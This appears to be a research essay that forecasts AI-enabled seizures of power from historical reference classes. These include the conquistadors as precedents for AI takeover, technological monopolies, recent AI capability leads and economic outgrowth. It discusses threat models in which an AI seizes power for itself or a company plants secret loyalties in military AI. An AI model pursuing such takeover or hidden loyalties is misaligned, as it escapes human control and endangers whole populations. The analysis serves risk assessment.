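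The project records whether the rivals fought, but a war can leave either side dominant, or neither. England fought the Dutch Republic three times between 1652 and 1674, but the Dutch were still dominant at sea after those wars. Spain overtook Portugal in the Americas without a war, after the Treaty of Tordesillas divided the newly discovered lands between them in 1494. A forecaster who used the 75% as the chance that a leading AI power would dominate its rivals would count the Anglo-Dutch wars as an English success and Spain's rise as a failure.

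The 75% is also a weak estimate of the risk of war. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, criticises the unclear definitions, the choice of cases and the failure to account for other causes of war. Allison concedes that the data set is small. With sixteen cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 93% even if the list were complete and the cases were independent.

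### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo drew a more alarming comparison in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was arguing against the view that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He was mainly concerned with an AI that seizes power for itself, but a small group of people who control powerful AI systems would also start with a technical advantage and very few followers.

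| Commander | Force at the start | Opponent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | About two years, 1519 to 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was larger still | About a year to reach the capital, forty to complete Spanish control |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Port cities and empires around the Indian Ocean | Seven years, 1506 to 1513, by Kokotajlo's dating |

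Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. Pánfilo de Narváez then landed with a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's and orders to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city soon after, and he returned the next year with tens of thousands of local allies.

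Pizarro also asked for a meeting with an emperor and then captured him. Albuquerque aimed instead to control the Indian Ocean's trade by holding strategic ports, and he sometimes fought opponents who had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. Early guns were slow to reload and played little part in the fighting. He gives a lot of credit to the Europeans' strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered several American societies, while the Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs. After reading more history, he listed three mistakes the Incas made: they let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush and kept obeying the emperor after the Spanish had captured him.

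In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror defeats one rival, gains allies from the victory and uses them against the next, so he never has to be stronger than all his enemies at once.

In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards were only about 1% of his army, so comparing 500 men with an empire of millions leaves out nearly everyone who fought for him. The two sides may have been about the same size.

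Cortés needed a huge number of supporters and succeeded because he recruited them, which makes his conquest a weaker analogy for a seizure in which AI replaces human supporters. It is a closer precedent for the more speculative scenario in which a group uses AI's skill at strategy and persuasion to win other people over.

### Disease and local allies

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. By some estimates, these diseases eventually killed 90% to 95% of the population of the Americas. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Barnett pointed out that Europeans took until the late nineteenth century to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases.

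Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also argued that disease changes the conclusion less than it seems to, because if a small force conquers a society 10,000 times its size, and an epidemic had cut that society's strength by 90%, the force still overcame odds of 1,000 to one. Barnett doubted that strength falls in proportion to population, because a state that has lost most of its people and leaders may no longer be able to organise an army.

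Neither of them could measure that loss of organisation, but the timing of the epidemic in Mexico provides some evidence. Kokotajlo wrote down forecasts before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests, and reported the results in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed many of his allies too. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly better than 50%. After reading three history books, he also withdrew an earlier caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos.

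But a 10% chance is a low bar for his argument. If Cortés would have won only one time in ten without smallpox, his victory should count as about a tenth of a success in a forecast for a country without an epidemic, and at 50% it should count as half. In Pizarro's case, Kokotajlo accepted that disease had helped start the civil war, but argued that Pizarro would have done just as well if the war had started for another reason. Even then, a divided opponent would be part of the explanation.

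Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* puts much more weight on these divisions. Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples, some of whom saw the Spanish as useful allies against the Aztecs. A commenter drawing on Restall added that the Spanish kept local elites and tribute systems in place for years, so in some areas they had merely replaced the Aztecs at the top, and direct control took far longer to establish.

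J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* goes further and disputes that Europeans had a general military advantage in this period. He argues that in much of Asia and Africa they held coastal positions because powerful land empires tolerated them. The commenter who recommended Sharman to Kokotajlo described the Portuguese in India as one very minor power among many and noted that they achieved little in Japan or China. The Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, who had no single empire to capture.

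Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but still thought "conquest" was the right word. He said that by the stricter standard, Alexander didn't conquer Persia either. He cares about when the conquered people lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the invaders take another century to control daily life. He also doubted that the Ottomans would have left the Indian Ocean's trade to the Portuguese if they could have taken it themselves.

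This is a reasonable answer for Mexico and Peru, which Spain ruled for about three centuries, until they won independence in the 1820s. It works less well for Albuquerque, who took a chain of ports while the neighbouring empires lost little territory. His case shows that a small force with a narrow technical advantage can take control of a trade network, which is different from seizing a government.

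### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked his cases to suit the conclusion. He noted that all three came from the same small part of Europe and the same few decades, and that he had predicted a third example existed before he found Albuquerque. He also wrote that the conquistadors' successes were not a few among many failed attempts. But he had searched for another successful conqueror, and a search for successes can't show how common failure was.

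When a listener at Kokotajlo's talk asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Some of the best-known failures are easy to name:

| Leader | Place and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León | Florida, 1521 | Calusa warriors fatally wounded him and the colonists left |
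| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | About 150 of 600 colonists survived |
| Francisco de Montejo | Yucatán, 1527 to 1535 | Maya resistance forced him to withdraw twice |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | Four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland are known to have survived |
| Diego de Almagro | Chile, 1535 to 1537 | He found no riches and returned to Peru |
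| Pedro de Mendoza | Río de la Plata, 1536 | Hunger and attacks weakened the colony, and the survivors abandoned Buenos Aires in 1541 |
| Hernando de Soto | Southeastern North America, 1539 to 1543 | He and about half of his 600 men died without conquering anything |
| Francisco Vázquez de Coronado | Southwestern North America, 1540 to 1542 | He found no wealthy empire and went back to Mexico |

Narváez's attempt to arrest Cortés isn't in the table because his target was another Spaniard. The table is incomplete but long enough to show how much the success rate depends on which expeditions the forecaster includes.

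| Expeditions counted | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Cortés and Pizarro, with six failures | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Cortés and Pizarro, with twelve failures | 2 | 14 | 14% |
| Cortés and Pizarro, with the eight failures above | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| The same ten, with four lesser conquests | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Cortés and Pizarro, with Ponce de León and Montejo only | 2 | 4 | 50% |

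Adding eight failures cuts the success rate from 100% to 20%. But adding only failures would make the estimate too low, the opposite of Kokotajlo's mistake, so a fair count also has to include less famous successes. Adding four of these raises the rate to 43%. They are Pedro de Alvarado's conquest in Guatemala, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada's in the highlands of Colombia, Pedro de Valdivia's in central Chile and the later campaign in Yucatán by Montejo's son.

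He reasonably objects to the 20% because most of the failed parties never met a large empire. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and the Spanish conquered both. De Soto and Coronado failed partly because the rich kingdoms they sought weren't there. A group that wants to seize a modern government already knows where it is, so failures of exploration are poor evidence about that group's chances. The last row therefore excludes all failures except the two in which armed resistance was clearly the main cause, which gives 50%.

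With so few cases, none of these rates is precise. The 95% confidence interval for two successes in ten expeditions is about 3% to 56%, and that assumes the expeditions were independent, when in fact Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out and copied his strategy. Learning can also help the defenders. If the first group to attempt a seizure with AI fails in public, governments will prepare for the next attempt, which the Incas had no chance to do.

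Albuquerque's success rate depends on whether we count campaigns or ports. His career looks like a success if treated as one campaign. Counting by port gives three successes in four attempts, because he captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but failed to take Aden in 1513. He didn't secure Hormuz until 1515, two years after the date Kokotajlo gives for the completion of the plan.

Failed invasions are also easier to forget. In the discussion after the talk, someone recalled reading that India had been conquered 19 times in 21 attempts, "or something like that". That success rate of about 90% may be inflated, because chroniclers had much more reason to record invaders who founded dynasties than raiders who turned back early.

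### From success rates to a forecast

A forecaster can use these classes to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a group attempts an AI-enabled seizure of a named rich democracy within ten years. The chance of a successful seizure is then 1% if the success rate is 20%, about 2.2% if it is 43%, and 5% if it is 100%. Correcting the list of conquistadors therefore lowers the forecast by a factor of between two and five, but the forecaster needs other evidence to estimate the 5% chance of an attempt.

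The expeditions are an imperfect guide even to that one step, because conquistadors attacked foreign societies that knew little about them, whereas the people best placed to seize a rich democracy with AI are mostly insiders. Robert Clive, who took over Bengal, is a closer match for the leaders of an AI company. He worked for the East India Company, which had sent him to set up a trading post and told him to keep out of local politics. In 1757 he won the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against about 50,000, largely because he had persuaded the commander of the opposing army to change sides. The company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. But Clive is one more famous success, and including him without looking for companies that tried and failed would repeat the original error.

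Bids for hegemony apply to a later stage, when a group that already controls a leading state tries to dominate others. In the earlier example, the chance of a seizure that lasts and then spreads abroad was 0.06%, assuming a 10% chance that it spreads. If every such ruler tried to dominate other states, replacing that 10% with Europe's 7% success rate would lower the result to 0.04%, while using the 24% from the combined record would raise it to 0.14%. Some rulers wouldn't try, just as the United States made no bid to rule the world while it alone had nuclear weapons.

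Success rates also depend on who decides to try. Plotters, generals and conquistadors tend to act when they think their chances are good. If AI improved everyone's chances, some people who would not have tried before would make an attempt. These new attempts might be no more likely to succeed than past ones, so the success rate could stay at 20% or 50% while the number of successful seizures rose several times over.

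## Monopolies on powerful technologies

The conquistadors' advantages shrank as their opponents learned about horses, steel and Spanish tactics. Several AI scenarios have a similar time limit. A group that plans to disable an army's computers has to act before the defenders have AI systems as good as its own. A company that plants a secret loyalty in military AI has to stay ahead of the auditors until the army has bought and deployed the systems, which could take years. The history of technological monopolies can suggest how long such a lead might last, and therefore for how many of the standard question's ten years a group would have an opportunity to seize power.

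People use "lead" for three different quantities:

- Time in first place is how long one actor has the best version of a technology, even if rivals are only slightly behind.
- A follower's lag is how long a rival takes to match what the leader had on a given date.
- Exclusive time is how long one actor has a capability that nobody else has at all.

Suppose a company releases a better model every month and its only rival is always six months behind. Each model spends one month in first place, the company stays in first place indefinitely, and each new capability is exclusive for six months. The period of exclusivity matters most for a seizure of power, but it is the hardest of these three durations to measure.

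Most economists would class AI as a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who introduced the term in the 1990s, defined it as one that spreads to most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. The atomic bomb is not one, since it has a single main use. Britain's industrial lead is therefore a closer precedent for a monopoly on AI than the US monopoly on the bomb, but the start and end of Britain's lead are much harder to date.

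### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. In the first month of this four-year monopoly, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It has not used a nuclear weapon in war since.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control nuclear technology and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused the terms. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he didn't attack. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe throughout these years. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international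 control.

The United States showed restraint during its nuclear monopoly partly because its means were limited. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. The monopoly therefore gave the country much less of an advantage in the first two years than its four-year length suggests. A lead in AI software might be usable sooner, because a developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has.

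American officials also expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had helped the Soviet project, and its first bomb closely copied an American design. Leaders who expect a monopoly to last for years are under less pressure to use it before it ends, so a government that expected to lose its lead in months might behave differently.

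A forecaster might count the American monopoly on atomic bombs as one case of a monopolist who did not try to dominate the world. With no attempts in one case, the Jeffreys estimate of the chance that a monopolist tries is 25% and the 95% upper limit is 95%, so the case hardly constrains a forecast. Who controlled the bombs within the United States also matters. A civilian commission held them, and in 1948 Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces. Atomic bombs would in any case have been of little use to someone who wanted to take over Washington and govern from it.

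### Industrial and commercial leads

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods to itself. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater took his knowledge of cotton spinning to the United States in 1789, and William Cockerill was building spinning machines in Belgium about ten years later.

Britain nevertheless stayed ahead for decades. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it became the largest manufacturer in the world around 1860 and that the United States overtook it between 1880 and 1900. During its lead, Britain enlarged its empire in Asia and Africa, but it never conquered its industrial rivals in Europe.

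Companies have kept some monopolies even longer, usually with the law's help. Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected his telephone company until 1894, and rivals had about half of American telephones by 1907. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. New competitors had reduced its share to about two-thirds by the time the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium from 1893 until Reynolds opened a plant in 1941.

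| Lead | Quantity measured | What ended it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, 1945 | Exclusive time | Soviet test, 1949 | 4.1 years |
| US hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Exclusive time | Soviet test of a weaker design in 1953, or of a two-stage bomb in 1955 | 0.8 or 3.1 years |
| British battleship *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Germany's lag | First German equivalent, 1909 | 2.8 years |
| Bell's telephone patents, 1876 | Exclusive time in one country | The patents expired | 18 years |
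| British manufacturing, about 1860 | Time in first place | American growth | About 30 years |
| Standard Oil, about 1880 | Time in first place | Rivals and the Supreme Court | About 30 years |
| Alcoa, 1893 | Exclusive time in one country | A new competitor | 48 years |

An average of these durations would mean very little, because they measure different quantities and because people remember long monopolies better than the many inventions that competitors copied within a year. The length of the hydrogen bomb monopoly also depends on whether the first Soviet design counts as equivalent to the American one. The company monopolies are also weaker precedents, because courts could end them only while the government was stronger than the company, and a company with enough military AI might not comply with a court order.

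Research on how technologies spread explains some of the variation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise, and few navies mastered them. Training a frontier AI model is extremely expensive, which should limit the number of rivals. But someone who steals a copy of the trained model avoids most of that cost, while someone who steals the plans for an aircraft carrier still has to build it.

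Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. That average is a poor estimate of how long a monopoly lasts because it includes the slowest countries, whereas a monopoly ends when the first rival catches up. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, although most countries still have none.

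In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain economic power from a general-purpose technology less by developing it first than by spreading it through their whole economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because it adopted machine tools more widely. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months would bring a country little economic power, though it could still be long enough for a cyberattack.

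### How long AI leads have lasted

Leads in AI have been much shorter than those in the table. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index and records which released model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had led, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those 17 leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

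Companies keep first place for longer than models do. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, but its o1-mini led for only 96 of them before o1 replaced it. First place can mean very little, though, because Epoch AI counts any improvement in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. In its July 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0.

The lead has since changed again. Globaia, a site that charts the same index, showed Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another that month.

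From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. Epoch AI measured this by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The equivalent figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was shorter, at three months.

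The lag varies a lot around these averages. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post about the WeirdML benchmark, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but a capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI's first. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

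A measure of hacking ability is more relevant to a power seizure than a general capability index. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

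AISI warned that this lag might not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. A later test supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, never gained full control of the target when tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, while the leading American models did so on 20. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

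No open model had matched the American models on the hardest exploits, so the length of their lead was still unknown. A forecaster should record it as "at least this long". Counting only capabilities followers have already matched would leave out the longest leads and make the average too short.

### Models kept from general release

Public rankings also leave out the time before a release. If a company uses a model internally for three months and rivals take four months after its release to match it, the company has had the model for seven months before rivals release one as good. Rivals may also have equally good unreleased models, which would make the exclusive period shorter or zero. Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its four-month estimate may be too low.

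In 2026 companies and governments restricted access to several models. Anthropic gave partners in its Project Glasswing early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). The partners used their early access for defence, but an attacker with the same access would have known about many of these flaws before anyone fixed them.

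That month the US government also began deciding who could use some new models. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default.

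Some restrictions were temporary, but Anthropic still sells Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers. According to TecAdmin, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that their companies had unreleased models stronger in mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, and that some might never reach the public. It also says that people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Neither company had made this a general policy. If one did, its best models might never appear in a public index, and outsiders could no longer measure how far ahead it was.

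Restricted access is not quite a monopoly. Mythos 5 was available to Anthropic, its partners and presumably parts of the government, any of which might notice if another misused it. But restriction reduces the number of people who could defend themselves with an equally good system, which is why exclusive access appears among the risk factors for AI-enabled coups.

### The chance that a lead lasts long enough

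If leads end at a constant rate and last *m* on average, the chance that one lasts at least as long as *t* is:

*P* = exp(−*t*/*m*)

This is the continuous version of the earlier formula for going several years without a seizure, with the end of the lead replacing the seizure as the event. The table applies it to a plan that needs one year.

| Source of the average | Average lead | Chance of lasting a year |
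|---|---|---|
| Models in first place since GPT-4 | 50 days | 0.07% |
| Lag of open models | 4 months | 5% |
| Lag of open models, stricter test | 6 months | 14% |
| Cyber lag, upper figure | 7 months | 18% |
| US nuclear monopoly | 4 years | 78% |

The 50-day figure is the time from February 2024 to June 2026 divided by 17 leads. Using lags as averages in the middle rows means assuming that no other closed developer catches up before the open models do, so those rows probably overstate exclusive time among developers.

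The 5% applies to a single lead. Ten years could contain thirty leads averaging four months, and the chance that at least one of them lasts a year is 78%. If leads average 50 days, ten years could contain 73, and the chance that at least one lasts a year is 5%. Suppose a year-long lead brings a 1% chance of an attempted seizure and half of attempts succeed. The ten-year probability of a seizure by this route is then about 0.4% with four-month leads and 0.02% with 50-day leads. Most of that difference comes from measuring the follower's lag instead of the time in first place.

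The assumption of a constant rate is questionable. It implies that the median lead should be about 35 days if the average is 50, but the actual median is about 49 days. Recent leads have been more regular than the formula predicts, which would make very long ones rarer. But GPT-4's lead of 352 days would have had a chance of less than one in a thousand if the average had always been 50 days. GPT-4 had fewer strong competitors, and if the industry became that concentrated again, the recent average would greatly underestimate the length of leads.

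### Automated research and longer leads

The main objection to relying on how long past monopolies lasted is that AI might soon do most AI research. The first developer to automate this research could build a better AI researcher, use it to build a still better one, and keep increasing its lead over everyone else. 80,000 Hours argues that a company could make such a lead permanent if its rivals started far enough behind or its first burst of progress was large enough.

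In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore start to grow far faster.

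If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of normal progress, not far short of the 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. Institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing normally while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts, legislatures and armies would have little time to respond, although an attacker would also have to wait for any factories and weapons it needed.

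Leads might stay short for several reasons. Followers can automate their research too. If a rival reaches the same point four months later and then accelerates in the same way, it stays four months behind, and it catches up once the leader runs out of easy improvements. Limited computing power may also hold the leader back, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, however many ideas they have. The leader could try to buy most of the world's chips, but rivals and governments would have time to object.

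Followers can also copy or steal. Espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two. AI developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at general tasks than at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block the most dangerous answers, leaving few for a copier to train on. If so, a company that withholds a capability also makes it harder to copy. Automation could also reduce leaks, because fewer people would know the secrets.

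The durations of recent AI leads are a reasonable guide to future ones while people still direct most AI research and several companies have similar capabilities. They provide little evidence about the period after one company has automated that research, when a long lead would be most dangerous.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, whose work on AI timelines appeared earlier, considers an economic route to dominance in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, so a larger economy might grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation:

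*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the speed of growth. If *k* = 0.01 and one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, the first is three times as large after 25 years and 11 times as large after 45. The equation gives infinite output for the first economy after 50 years, so it can only describe growth until physical limits slow it.

One objection Davidson considers is that the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. To prevent this, it would need more than half. He thinks that is plausible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A share can't rise eightfold from 25%, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which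 would rise from 1:3 to 8:3.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its current level. The United States could still keep its share of world output and grow from there, or it could reduce its trade gradually instead.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American system might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, leaving the robots and the knowledge in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only with a determined and well-coordinated effort, and he is unsure whether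 any country would make one.

He suggests that one reason a country might make that effort is that a small group has already taken it over in a coup. In that case the economic dominance follows the seizure, so it doesn't add to the probability in the standard question. It could raise the chance that control later spreads abroad, which was 10% in the earlier example.

Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could also do it. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than everyone else, or about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nearly nine times before its rivals caught up. Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year after general AI arrived, though he later came to think faster growth was more plausible. With yearly doubling, the company would need a lead of 8.6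 years. The chance of such a lead is about 12% if leads average four years and practically zero if they average four months. With monthly doubling, the company would need a lead of only 8.6 months, and the chance of that is about 12% even if leads average four months. The calculation ignores growth in everyone else's capital and assumes that no government intervenes while a private company builds an industrial base larger than the government's own.

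## Comparing the estimates on one question

Counts of coups and counts of elected leaders who ended democracy can be used directly to answer the standard question about one named rich democracy over ten years, because both give a rate per country-year. The other reference classes require at least one more probability that isn't in the historical record.

| Class | Events and exposure | Raw figure | Ten-year probability | What the figure omits |
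|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups in all states | 245 successes in about 12,000 country-years | 2.0% a year | 19% | Self-coups, which would raise it to about 23%, and takeovers by outsiders |
| Coups in democracies with incomes above $26,000 | None in about 1,000 country-years | 0.05% a year (Jeffreys) | 0.5% | The same, and any dependence between allied countries |
| Elected leaders, all democracies | 96 episodes began in 4,374 country-years, and 65 of 84 finished ones ended in breakdown | 1.7% a year | 16% if every breakdown counts as a seizure | Whether any step broke the constitution |
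| Elected leaders, rich democracies | Four breakdowns in about 1,400 country-years | 0.29% a year | 0.4% if none counts as a seizure, 2.8% if all do | The same |
| Bids for hegemony | None of six in Europe, or roughly 6 of 25 worldwide | 7% or 24% a bid | Open | How often anyone tries, and how the group came to control its own state |
| Conquests by small expeditions | Two of ten | 20% an expedition | Open | How often anyone tries |
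| Monopolies on technologies | Leads of about four months in AI, four years for the atomic bomb | A duration | Open | How often a group with a lead tries, and how often it succeeds |

The open cells could hold almost any number, depending on how likely an attempt is. If the conquistadors' 20% success rate applied to AI-enabled attempts, a 2.5% chance of an attempt would put the ten-year probability of a seizure at 0.5%, the same as the estimate from the record of rich democracies. A 95% chance of an attempt would put it at 19%, the same as the estimate from the record of all states. So someone who cites Cortés to support a high forecast is relying mostly on an unstated belief about the chance of an attempt.

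The same is true of monopolies. If leads average four months, about 1.5 leads in ten years would last at least a year. If half of attempts succeed, groups would have to attempt a seizure in about 0.7% of those long leads to produce an estimate of 0.5%, and in 28% of them to produce 19%. For hegemony, even a good estimate of the attempt rate would not fill its cell in the table, because bids for hegemony come after the event in the standard question.

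### The size of the swing

For coups, the estimate for all states is about 38 times the estimate for the richest democracies. The ratio is about 80 for democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975, excluding Thailand. It would be about 6 if the true risk in the richest democracies were 3%, the 95% upper limit.

The choice of reference class matters even more for some other forecasts about AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, using reference classes as different as asteroid strikes, product recalls and the animals that died out after humans arrived. His starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a ratio of about 1,700, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His estimate of the share of human resources that AI would control ranged only from 5% to 60%.

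Freitas-Groff thinks such comparisons have some use despite reference class tennis. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a table at least shows which ones a forecaster has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his table, the high estimates of extinction risk depend on comparing AI with humans' effect on other species. Here, a central estimate much above 3% for a rich democracy has to rely on countries that are poorer or whose democracy is already in decline, or on an argument about AI.

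### Changing one choice at a time

| Choice | Estimates compared | Ratio | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | All states, 19%; richest democracies, 0.5% | 38 | Yes |
| One country or several | One of the richest democracies, 0.5%; at least one of 35, 16% | 32 | No |
| Whether the country is already in an autocratization episode | Rich democracies since 1990, 2.8%; democracies in an episode, 77% | 28 | Yes, if breakdowns count as seizures |
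| Whether dismantling checks counts as a seizure | None of the four cases, 0.4%; all four, 2.8% | 7 | No |
| Period, for coups in all states | The 1970s, 34%; since 2011, 7% | 5 | Yes |
| List of coups | Cline Center, 31%; Archigos, 7% to 13% | 2 to 4 | Partly |
| How long control has to last | Seven days, 0.7%; two days, 1.2% | 1.7 | No |
| Formula for a zero count | Laplace, 1.0%; Quigley and colleagues, 0.4% | 2.5 | Yes |

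The two-day threshold would add the 2002 removal of Hugo Chávez to the wider class of rich democracies if Venezuela's income was above the cutoff. The figure for 35 countries assumes that each country's risk is independent of the others'.

The choice of reference class changes the estimate most, but the number of countries changes it nearly as much. The 16% chance of a coup somewhere among the richest democracies and the 0.5% chance for Canada come from the same evidence, despite the gap between them. The 19% chance for an average state is close to the 16% but comes from different evidence. Forecasters can remove this kind of apparent disagreement by naming the country.

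Some estimates also seem to contradict each other only because they count different events. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, a list of forecasts posted in October 2025, cites a V-Dem finding that 73% of autocratization episodes since the mid-1990s were later reversed. Both this figure and the 77% breakdown rate from Boese and colleagues can be right, because a country whose democracy breaks down and later recovers counts toward both, and V-Dem's figure isn't limited to countries that began as democracies. The breakdown rate is more relevant to the standard question, which requires only a week of control.

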